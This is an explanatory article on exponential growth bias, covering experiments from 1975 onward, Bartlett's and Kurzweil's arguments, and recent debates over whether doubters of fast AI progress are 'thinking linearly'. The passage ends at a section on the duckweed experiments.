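# The claim that human intuition is linear, and the research on exponential growth bias

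## Linear growth, exponential growth and four judgements about them

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate where a compounding process will end up, given its growth rate or past values. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, the economists Levy and Tasoff trace the first published experiment on it to 1975, and they treat the bias as one possible reason people save too little and take out very expensive loans. Outside research, a looser version of the idea is that the human mind is linear and expects the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten did. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to soon overtake human abilities often use this version to explain why others disagree with them.

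Someone who doubts an exponential forecast may have misunderstood growth, or may disagree about the world. *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". That diagnosis fits some doubters badly, including the futurist Ramez Naam. The host of the blog Noahpinion, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), credited him with predicting the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that popular trend lines credit to AI models with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trend-line estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure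 and 41 times Google's. Many of those trend lines start from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. The two sides therefore disagree about what to measure and how well a benchmark represents real work.

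### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly when it increases by the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. In *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, Donella Meadows and colleagues illustrate the difference with a miser. If he hides $10 under the mattress every year, his hoard grows linearly. If he invests $100 at 7 per cent, his money grows exponentially through compounding, because each year's interest joins the balance and earns interest too.

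A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 in its first year could be growing linearly or exponentially. If it gains 1 every year, it reaches 11 after ten years, but if it doubles every year, it reaches 1,024, about 93 times as much.

A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and adds *d* per period reaches *x*₀ + *dt* after *t* periods. If it instead grows at a rate *r* per period, it reaches *x*₀(1 + *r*)ᵗ. Linear extrapolation means forecasting with the first formula, however the quantity actually grows.

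A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett estimates it by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, a shortcut he wanted every American to learn. At 5 per cent a year, a quantity doubles in about 14 years and quadruples in about 28. The 70 is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, and the shortcut works only for small rates. For a quantity that grows 100 per cent a year, it gives 0.7 years instead of one. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is the growth rate as a decimal.

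Equal distances on a graph's ordinary scale represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Linear growth appears as a curve that gets flatter over time. For example, the curve for the quantity that adds 1 a year rises only about a seventh as far in the tenth year as in the first.

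In *English transcript of Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, Bartlett describes having students plot the price of gall bladder surgery since 1950, when it cost $361, on a logarithmic scale. The early points lay on a line of about 6 per cent inflation a year and the later ones on a steeper line of almost 10 per cent. The students used a ruler to extend the steeper line to the year 2000 and got $25,000. This was exponential extrapolation, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. The complaint that people are "thinking in straight lines" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which scale the line is on.

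### Why a short stretch looks straight

The example of the miser's $100 also shows why linear expectations persist in daily life. The table compares simple interest, which adds $7 a year, with compound interest at the same 7 per cent.

| Years | Simple interest | Compound interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $107.00 | $107.00 |
| 2 | $114.00 | $114.49 |
| 5 | $135.00 | $140.26 |
| 10 | $170.00 | $196.72 |
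| 30 | $310.00 | $761.23 |

After two years the difference is 49 cents. After thirty, the straight line misses more than half the money.

Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Over a short step of length *h*, the curve rises by its slope times *h*, plus a bend roughly proportional to *h*². Halving *h* therefore halves the straight part but cuts the bend to about a quarter. For exponential growth, what counts as a short stretch depends on the doubling time. A line that matches the curve's starting slope falls short of the curve by about a quarter of one per cent after a tenth of a doubling time, 15 per cent after one doubling time and 99 per cent after ten.

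Over a single compounding period, the straight-line answer is exactly right because no interest has yet earned interest. Three-quarters of the Americans whom Levy and Tasoff tested got such a question exactly right. Similarly, someone who plans a month ahead for a quantity that doubles every ten years makes almost no error by thinking linearly. Because linear and exponential growth differ so little over short spans, they are hard to tell apart in a short record, where a few noisy points can fit a line about as well as an exponential. The points may also fit an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens toward a ceiling.

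### Four judgements in one word

Someone who calls a person's thinking "linear" may be criticising any of four judgements: calculation, continuation, recognition and persistence. A person can do well at one and badly at another.

Calculation means working out a result from a stated growth rate, such as what $100 at 7 per cent will be worth in 30 years. The question contains all the information needed, so whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on later events. Participants in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (2020), a survey in seven US states, answered five such questions, three about bank balances and two about the spread of a disease. The researchers marked each answer correct or incorrect and used the results to build an index of bias. Such an index is rather crude, since people can get a compounding question wrong without neglecting compounding. When Levy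 and Tasoff asked about an account with regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the deposits, which is a mistake in addition.

Continuation means extending a series of past values, for example using the last few weeks' case numbers to predict the number some weeks from now. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, asked people around the world to do this with real COVID-19 data. Participants have to infer the growth rate from the numbers and then apply it, and the correct answer depends on what the epidemic went on to do. A low answer may come from poor arithmetic or from a belief that governments will step in.

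Recognition means seeing whether data points lie on a line, an exponential or an S-curve. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend scatterplots with linear or exponential trends and varying amounts of noise. People extended the linear plots precisely and with little bias, which counts against the idea that they are bad at extrapolation in general. But a low answer on an exponential plot could mean either that the person took the curve for something straighter or that they saw it correctly and continued it too gently.

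Specialists also disagree about recognition. The position paper *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fitted an S-curve to data that METR reads as exponential, and concluded that growth had already begun to slow. Later measurements contradicted its forecast, which comes first among the failed predictions of levelling off in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The forecast was an underestimate, but it is hard to call it linear thinking, because the paper considered exponential growth and rejected it for an S-curve.

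Persistence is the judgement of whether growth will continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a baby that doubles its weight in four months. He uses the name "trillion pound baby fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that the baby will keep doubling until it leaves for college. An eight-pound newborn growing at that rate would pass a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. That forecast is absurd even though the calculation is correct. Babies are an easy case because everyone has seen how they turn out, while no such record exists for a new technology.

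In *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, Meadows and colleagues extended the 1960s economic and population growth rates of ten large countries to the year 2000. At those rates, Japan's output per person, which was less than a third of the American figure in 1968, would be more than double the American figure by 2000. They wrote that such values would almost certainly not come about and that most people "intuitively and correctly reject" them. But they added that anyone who rejects the extrapolation also rejects the assumption that nothing in the system will change, and must specify which factor will change, by how much and when. That is a reasonable demand, and by the same logic anyone who extends the curve should explain why those factors will stay the same.

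A forecast can also be too low even when it assumes exponential growth. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that the best model would complete about half the time by the end of the year. The longest such task was then about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Cotra extended this exponential trend, raised the result slightly in case growth had sped up, and predicted 24 hours. By early March the estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative and doubted the growth rate behind it.

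### The chessboard, the lily pond and Albert Bartlett

The popular idea is far older than the experiments. In a legend recorded since the thirteenth century, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on, doubling on each square. The king thinks this modest and agrees. The tenth square takes 512 grains, the twenty-first more than a million, and the last about 9.2 quintillion (92 followed by seventeen zeros). Bartlett put the whole board at roughly 400 times the world's wheat harvest of 1990. He also pointed out that each square holds more than all the earlier squares together, a property of doubling that is easy to miss. For example, the fourth square has eight grains, and the first three have seven in total.

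People now often cite the story as evidence about the brain. A column from Triodos Investment Management, an asset manager, calls the ruler "a linear thinker" and says the rest of us have "fossil brains" that cannot cope with exponential growth. The column puts 9.2 billion grains on the last square, which is too low by a factor of a billion.

The lily pond is a French children's riddle, which Meadows and colleagues retold in *The Nature of Exponential Growth*. A lily doubles in size every day and will cover the whole pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half. On which day is that? The answer is the twenty-ninth, which leaves one day to save the pond. Five days before the end, the lily covers only about 3 per cent of the pond, so the owner might understandably see no problem.

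Both puzzles are good tests of calculation but test nothing else. The storyteller states the rule of growth at the start and guarantees, as nobody does for a real technology, that it will hold to the last square or the last day. Neither the king nor the pond owner has to find the rule in messy data or ask whether it will continue.

Bartlett, who taught physics at the University of Colorado, did more than most to turn the puzzles into a general complaint about humanity. He first gave his lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* in September 1969. By the time he died in 2013 he had given it 1,742 times, according to Boing Boing's *The bacteria-in-a-bottle thought experiment* (2026). The lecture opened with the claim that "the greatest shortcoming of the human race" is our failure to understand the exponential function.

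His best-known illustration is a bottle of bacteria that double in number every minute. One bacterium goes in at 11:00 and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is still 97 per cent empty. If the bacteria find three more empty bottles at 11:58, all four bottles are full by 12:02, only two minutes after the first.

Bartlett meant this as a warning about population and fossil fuels. A University of Colorado (2005) notice for the talk gives his "first law of sustainability", that growth in population or in rates of consumption cannot be sustained. He thought people who understood exponentials would see that growth has to stop. Ray Kurzweil starts from a similar complaint but draws the opposite conclusion. His accelerating-returns argument is that technological progress compounds and will bring the future much sooner than intuition suggests.

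One of Bartlett's examples shows that people can understand exponential growth and still be wrong about whether it will continue. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year for a very long time, and a 1975 advertisement gave the doubling time of demand as 10 or 12 years. Had that growth continued, the country would have used more electricity in the following decade than in all its previous history. By Bartlett's account, the industry expected the growth to go on forever, but it stopped for reasons that had nothing to do with anyone's grasp of arithmetic.

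## The argument that people think in straight lines while technology compounds

The electricity industry in Bartlett's example expected growth to continue, but growth stopped. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, thinks forecasters of technology usually make the opposite mistake. He made this criticism in *Promise and Peril* (2000). Its best-known version appeared a few months later in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" one.

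On the linear view, the next hundred years will bring a hundred years of progress at today's pace, but on the exponential view they will bring far more because the pace keeps rising. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

### Why Kurzweil thinks people get it wrong

Part of Kurzweil's explanation is that short stretches of an exponential curve look straight, so someone who looks back over a year or two sees steady progress. He also argues that recent experience dominates people's memories and that they adapt to whatever pace they live with, so even those old enough to remember slower times tend to project the current pace forward. Kurzweil adds that a thousand years ago, growth was so slow that people who expected the future to resemble the past were right.

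Kurzweil's favourite example comes from a debate about Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in *Wired* about self-replicating machines built at the scale of molecules. A Nobel laureate on the panel, whom Kurzweil does not name, dismissed the worry, saying that nobody would see such machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that the work might well take a hundred years at today's pace, but that the pace was doubling every decade, so it would take only 25 calendar years.

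The reply works only if the laureate meant years of progress at the current rate. He may have meant a date that already allowed for some acceleration, or simply "not in my lifetime".

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, tells a similar story about James Watson, the codiscoverer of the structure of DNA. At a conference in 2003, Watson said that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that they would take five to ten years. Such drugs may still arrive sooner than Watson predicted, but they did not arrive within Kurzweil's ten years. The weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly by making people less hungry.

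The book's example of the human genome fits the diagnosis less well than Kurzweil suggests. In 1990, he writes, sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome. Even with the advances they expected, they thought the whole job would take a century or more, and it took less than fifteen years. But a straight line from that first year's output gives 10,000 years. An estimate of a century is equivalent to expecting output to double roughly every eleven years, while finishing in fifteen required it to double about every 14 months. The biochemists allowed for growth and badly underestimated its rate. (In the 2001 essay, the critics of the genome project say "thousands of years", which really is a straight-line forecast.)

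Kurzweil also calls this kind of error "scientist's pessimism", by which he means that researchers become so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will be. This seems to describe the biochemists better.

He also recognises the opposite mistake. During the internet bubble of 1997 to 2000, he writes, investors bid up shares far beyond what even exponential growth could justify. He thinks people generally overestimate short-term progress, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate long-term progress. Linear thinking can explain only the underestimate, because a straight line continuing at today's pace immediately falls below an accelerating curve.

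### Checking the 20,000 years

Suppose the pace of progress doubles every ten years, and call today's pace 1. After *t* years the pace is 2^(*t*/10). Adding up the pace over *T* years, by integration, gives the total progress in years at today's pace:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1)

The first factor is about 14.4. The total over a hundred calendar years is about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years of progress take about 30 calendar years. Crediting each decade with the pace it reaches only at its end gives Kurzweil's figures. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the first half of the third as another 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. Ten decades counted this way total 20,460 years of progress.

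| If the pace doubles every decade | Kurzweil | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years for a century of progress | 25 | 29.9 |
| Calendar years for the first 20 years of progress after 2000 | 14 | 12.5 |
| Calendar years for the next 20 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Progress in the twentieth century, at the pace of 2000 | 20 to 25 years | 14.4 years |
| Progress in the twenty-first century, at the pace of 2000 | 20,000 years | 14,800 years |

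Some of these errors make progress look faster and some slower, but correcting them still leaves the twenty-first century with about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, as Kurzweil says. The assumed doubling time matters far more. If the pace doubled every fifteen years, the century would bring about 2,200 years of progress, and if it doubled every twenty, about 900.

In a message to a futurists' mailing list, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Jim Fehlinger (2000) worked backwards from Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress to a yearly table, which reaches 71 years of progress by 2025 and 108 by 2030. He then applied the curve to Robert Heinlein's 1956 novel *The Door into Summer*, which has household robots by 1970. By his estimate, the world had made about 350 years of progress at the 1956 pace by 2000, but it still had no such robots. He suspected that people's hopes may also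 grow exponentially, in which case the linear forecast could be more realistic even if Kurzweil's curve is right.

*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, offers a different check, based on a doubling every decade, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. If that had always been the rate, the post points out, the ten years to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the previous million years. It concludes that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong. Kurzweil's view that the acceleration has itself sped up partly answers this, because doublings would then have taken longer in the past and the earlier ages would add up to more.

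He has less of an answer to the post's other question, what "progress" measures. He refers to the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in fundamental technical approach, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as one. The post's author admits that the 20,000 years sounded plausible at first, and guesses that people are not very good at thinking about exponentials. If so, this difficulty with exponentials led the author to accept too much growth.

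It can also mislead a critic. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, treats the 14 years and the 7 as the start of a series and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If every block of progress took half as long as the one before, all the blocks would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the pace doubles every decade, the third block of 20 years' progress takes about 4.5 calendar years, not 3.5, and total progress stays finite at every date.

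### Why progress might compound

Kurzweil expects the pace of technological progress to rise because people use today's tools to build better ones. His 2001 essay includes a simple model of this for computers. In it, the computing power a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. So knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also rises exponentially, which increases the growth rate.

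He plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century as evidence. By his reading, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

The model depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If each new piece of knowledge helps less than the last, so that *V* grows only with the square root of *W*, the feedback is still there, but the same equations give computing power that rises in a straight line. Exponential growth therefore requires both that better tools help to make better tools and that this help doesn't weaken as knowledge accumulates. Only data can show whether it weakens.

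### The argument in five premises

People who use this argument against critics of a forecast rarely write out all its steps. In full, it needs something like these:

1. People extrapolate in straight lines.
2. The relevant technology grows exponentially.
3. It will keep growing exponentially for long enough to produce the predicted result.
4. The quantity on the graph tracks the capability that matters.
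5. Critics doubt the forecast because they extrapolate in straight lines.

The forecast depends only on the claims about technology (2, 3 and 4). If the technology compounds, keeps compounding and brings the capability with it, the forecast will come true whatever people's intuitions are. The claims about minds (1 and 5) are meant to explain why people disagree with the forecast. Evidence that every critic misjudges compound interest would not make it more likely to come true.

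Psychologists can test whether people extrapolate in straight lines by giving them growth problems. It is harder to test whether this is why critics disagree with forecasts of exponential progress. A researcher would have to give the critics such problems, then see whether those who do worst are the most doubtful and whether correcting their errors changes their minds. The bias is common among the public, but that is weak evidence that it explains the doubts of a specialist who has plotted the same data as the forecaster.

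Experiments on people's intuitions cannot establish that computing power or AI ability grows exponentially, or how long the growth will last. Those are questions of engineering and economics, and Kurzweil answers them in those terms, arguing that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits.

Most experiments also don't measure what Kurzweil means by "linear", which is assuming that progress will continue at a constant pace. The participants who got Levy and Tasoff's savings questions wrong had instead miscalculated. People can easily make either error without the other. Someone who cannot work out a doubling time may still be certain that everything is speeding up, so poor results on bank balances are only indirect evidence for Kurzweil's claim.

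Kurzweil does not always keep to his own meaning. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he says that people have lived through the acceleration but "assume that it's going to stop" or don't think about it. Someone who expects it to stop is judging whether the trend will persist, and need not have any trouble understanding exponential growth. In a later newspaper article, *Expect exponential progress* (2008), the explanation is only that people "think linearly".

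### When the graph and the capability part ways

Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how a critic can accept the exponential and still reject the forecast. In an exchange of letters published in *Technology Review*, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he agreed that the number of transistors on a chip had grown exponentially and would go on growing for a while. But people use the chips, he wrote, and "that's where exponential change stops!" He asked whether word processors had helped anyone write better than Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu. (Socrates is an odd choice, since he left no writings.)

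Dertouzos disputed the link between the graph and the capability (4), so the charge that he was thinking in straight lines doesn't address his point. He answered the charge anyway, but took "linear thinking" to mean building on existing ideas, which is different from assuming a constant pace. His own argument is weaker for machines that do the work without a human user. He knew such machines were possible, and thought there was no basis for saying whether machine intelligence would arrive.

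Kurzweil agrees in the 2001 essay that sufficient hardware is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and he expected much of the missing software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he arrived at his best-known date, 2045 for the "singularity", his name for change so fast that it ruptures human history. The date nonetheless appears to come largely from extending hardware trends, together with a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt society.

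Chess is one case in which the link held. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, which Kurzweil attributes to computing power doubling every year. But if each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in ability, and someone who expected steady improvement would be right.

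### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, revived the argument in September 2025 in a blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Commentary on AI reminded him of the first weeks of 2020. Politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility, he wrote, long after anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend in cases. The journalist Max Read, in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, later described COVID-19 as the comparison that AI's keenest followers now use.

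Schrittwieser complains about two habits. Some people try two successive AI models, notice little difference and conclude that progress has stalled. Kurzweil makes a similar point about short stretches of a curve, but the people he describes see a rising line rather than a flat one. Others watch an AI system make mistakes at a task and conclude that it will never do the task well. This isn't linear extrapolation, because AI systems could barely attempt many of these tasks a few years earlier, and a straight line through that much improvement would eventually reach human level.

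Unlike many who make the charge, Schrittwieser also argues for the claims about technology. He cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete and, to link these to real work, an OpenAI test that compares AI output with that of professionals in dozens of occupations. He extended the trends to predict that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. The estimate Cotra cited in March 2026 was already over eight hours, though only for tasks that the model would complete about half the time.

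The comparison with the 2020 epidemic assumes that the cause of AI's growth and the meaning of its measurements are understood, both of which the critics dispute. Epidemiologists knew that cases were multiplying because each infected person infected several others, and infection counts measured something close to what people feared. An epidemic also runs short of people to infect, so the analogy supports fast growth for a while but doesn't show how long it will last.

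Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, argued in April 2026 that people evolved for a linear world, so their intuition fails when they face the exponential trends behind AI.

### Whether people evolved to think in straight lines

Suleyman's account is partly plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Our ancestors did meet many things that change by equal amounts. A hunter who throws a spear at a running animal has to project the animal's path in a nearly straight line, and hunters who did this well presumably got more food. But our ancestors also met compounding, in spreading fires, infections and swarms of insects. And if technology shaped their expectations, it should have led them to expect no progress rather than steady progress. Kurzweil himself writes that people who lived at the time of the first tools would have noticed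 little technological change even in a thousand years.

Even if everyone extrapolated in straight lines, they could have learned the habit rather than inherited it. Kurzweil's own explanation, that short stretches look straight and people get used to the current pace, requires only ordinary learning. Schools also teach children to draw straight lines through points years before they teach compound growth. Ciccione and colleagues' participants extended linear graphs precisely, but they had all grown up with such experience, so their precision could be either learned or inherited.

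People with little schooling make a better test of whether linear intuition is inborn. Stanislas Dehaene, who later worked on that graph study, and three colleagues reported a well-known experiment with such people in 2008 in *Log or Linear?* They asked members of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words, to place quantities from 1 to 10 along a line. The Mundurucu gave the small numbers more room than the large ones, much as a logarithmic scale does. American adults spaced the number words evenly, and the researchers concluded that even spacing comes with education. The task involved no forecasting, so it cannot show how the Mundurucu would predict growth. But it does suggest that people's first sense of number depends more on ratios than on equal steps, which counts against the idea that evolution gave us a linear mind.

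## The first experiments on exponential growth and their flaws

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), by the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, tested forecasts directly, unlike the Mundurucu study. Researchers still quote its main result, and most of the early experiments that followed were attempts to explain or eliminate it.

### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years after the last figure. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, because the series is eˣ for *x* from 1 to 5, rounded to whole numbers, where e is about 2.718. At *x* = 10 the function reaches 22,026, which *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives as the best prediction for the same five figures.

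According to a summary by the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. If the correct answer is 22,026, those limits are about 11,000 and 2,200.

In this test, people had to continue a series, and an answer was "correct" if it matched the function the experimenters had used to make the series. The pollution index was fictional, so there were no real later values to check the answers against.

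### The right rule with the wrong rate

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized the answers with a formula in which people respond to the series e^(*bx*) roughly as if it were α·e^(β*bx*). Here *b* is the growth rate, and β is the share of that rate that people take into account, so someone with a β of 1 sees the growth in full. α raises or lowers the answers whatever the growth rate, and the later papers describe it as a willingness to produce large numbers. In the 1975 data, α was about 1 or a little higher. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

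Timmers and Wagenaar restate the formula with α inside the power, so that it applies again at every step. The two versions agree when α is 1. If α is 1.2, then after five steps it multiplies the answer by about 2.5 in their version but by only 1.2 in the original.

The table continues the pollution index in three ways. The middle column adds the last observed increase, 93, every year. The right-hand column shows how a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 would continue the index.

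| Years after the last figure | True function | Straight line | α = 1, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 2 | 1,097 | 334 | 221 |
| 3 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 4 | 8,103 | 520 | 330 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 613 | 403 |

This person's prediction for the fifth year is what the index should reach in the first. Assuming that the index would keep rising by 93 a year would have given a higher and more accurate answer, so calling an answer like this "linear thinking" understates the error.

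Calling intuition linear is also inaccurate because, when people predicted each year in turn instead of making a single leap, they multiplied by the same factor at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), call this the most direct evidence that people use the correct rule with the wrong parameters. In the right-hand column, the yearly increase more than doubles, from 33 to 73, whereas linear extrapolation would have kept it constant. The psychologists who began this research therefore concluded that people expect growth to compound, but far too slowly.

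The formula describes people's answers but not necessarily how they reach them. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) discusses it among "as-if" models, which are meant only to predict what people will believe or do.

### Series that fall

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted to present exponential growth so that "the average man in the street" could understand it. They borrowed an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had found that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 much better than the same product written in ascending order. The first few steps of the descending version give large numbers, from which people can tell that the result will be large. Timmers and Wagenaar reasoned that growth might be easier to judge if people saw it as decline. Rising petrol prices, for instance, can be shown as a fall in the amount of petrol a dollar buys.

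Thirty-five students in Utrecht worked through 21 falling series, each covering the years 1971 to 1975. They had 30 seconds for each series and were told not to use formal mathematics. One group predicted the value for 1980 "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", so they were meant to assume the trend would persist rather than judge whether it would.

The best quarter of this group gave essentially correct answers. For the person in the middle, β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on how large the numbers were at the start, compared with about 0.20 for the rising series of 1975. As an example, take a series that starts near 25,000 and halves every year, which leaves about 1,520 in 1975 and 46 in 1980. With the fitted values of α and β, the formula gives these predictions:

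| Position in the group | Predicted value for 1980 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46 |
| Better than three-quarters of the group | 47 |
| Middle of the group | 103 |
| Worse than three-quarters of the group | 393 |

The middle answer is a little over twice the correct value. For a series that doubles every year, someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 would be wrong by a factor of about 16.

Falling series can also test whether people extrapolate linearly, which rising series can't. On a rising series, extrapolating in a straight line and underestimating the growth rate both give answers that are too low. On a falling series, a straight line still gives answers that are too low, but underestimating the rate of decline gives answers that are too high. A line through the last two figures of the halving series reaches zero within a year, so someone extrapolating linearly would expect the quantity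 to disappear much too early. The typical participant expected too much of it to be left, so Timmers and Wagenaar rejected linear extrapolation as an explanation of these answers.

They gave a second group the value that each series would reach in 1980 and asked for the year. These students did better still. Even the student at the worse end of the middle half answered 1980 for the series with the smallest starting numbers and 1982 for the others. Forecasters may therefore look much less biased when they estimate when a threshold will be crossed than when they estimate a quantity, even for the same growth.

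Timmers and Wagenaar explain why falling numbers help so much by pointing to the range of possible answers. A falling series has already covered most of the distance to its end point and can't go below zero, so people's guesses land roughly in the right region. In a rising series, the correct answer is far larger than any number shown. In the 1975 data, the people who did well had a higher α and about the same β as everyone else, meaning they were more willing to name a big number but no better at seeing how fast the series grew. Timmers and Wagenaar compare the rising task to a strength test with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which can't distinguish the strong from the weak because nobody can lift it.

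This comparison is a reason not to treat the 1975 result as a measure of how well people understand growth. If almost everyone fails a task, the task is hard, but the results give little information about how people differ. Anyone trying to explain a particular critic's doubts needs that information.

### Which curve gets there first

The same paper includes an experiment with graphs. Twenty-seven students looked at 72 pictures over two days. Each picture showed the first part of two curves, one going up and the other going down. One curve grew steadily steeper and the other flattened out. The students had to say which would reach the edge of the picture first, although both would always reach it at the same moment.

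The students chose the flattening curve 67 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased group would have chosen it about half the time. The effect was large for sharply bent curves and absent for gentle ones. Half the pictures were mirror images of the others, so the steepening curve sometimes went down and the flattening one up. This made almost no difference. The error depended on whether the bend still lay ahead, not on whether the curve was rising or falling.

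Timmers and Wagenaar concede that linear extrapolation would produce exactly this result. Someone who continues both curves as straight lines will have the flattening one reach the edge too early and the steepening one too late. So linear thinking explains one experiment in their paper well but can't explain another.

### More figures, lower answers

A natural remedy is to give people more data. G. V. Jones suggested in 1977 that people fit a polynomial, a sum of powers such as *x*, *x*² and *x*³, to what they see. The more points a series has, the more powers the simplest exact fit can need, and the faster that fit will rise beyond the last point. If Jones was right, people who see more data should make higher forecasts.

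Wagenaar and Timmers predicted the opposite because they suspected that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring figures, which shrink when more figures cover the same stretch of a curve. They tested 128 psychology students in Leiden, who saw three, five or seven points from the same curves and had 20 seconds for each problem. For the pollution series, the three-point version was 3, 20 and 148, and the seven-point version was 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The table compares the polynomial forecasts for that series with those from the formula that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' answers.

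| Figures shown | Simplest polynomial | Students (fitted, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | 320 |

Jones's account works for three figures but not for five or seven. The exponential forecast that Wagenaar and Timmers use is about 8,100 in every row, so everyone's forecast was far too low, and the people with the most information gave the lowest forecasts.

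But fewer figures didn't make the students better at seeing growth. The fitted β was close to zero in all three conditions, at −0.09, 0.07 and 0.03, and only α changed. Wagenaar and Timmers conclude that a few widely spaced figures give people a feeling that the answer will be large, without making them more sensitive to how fast the series rises.

That insensitivity is clearest when the growth rate changes. The slowest series multiplied by 2.7 at each step and the fastest by almost 5. By the paper's calculation, students who saw five figures should have multiplied the last one by 55 in the slowest case and by about 600 in the fastest. Their fitted answers multiplied it by 2.9 and 3.5, which is nearly the same multiple regardless of the growth rate.

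The design may have made the students look worse than they were, because only four of the 16 problems were purely exponential. In the other 12, the experimenters had added a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 to every figure, to recreate the mixture used in earlier experiments. With 100 added, the pollution index becomes 103, 107, 120, 155 and 248, and the ratio between successive figures is not constant. A student who looked for ratios, the right method for an exponential series, would have seen it fail on three problems out of four and might reasonably have given it up.

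### Duckweed

The experiments with tables don't show whether people misjudge growth or just handle large numbers badly. Wagenaar and Timmers addressed this in *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (1979) with three experiments in which people judged growth without numbers. The experiments drew on the lily pond riddle but tested how people perceive growth rather than how they reason from a stated rule.

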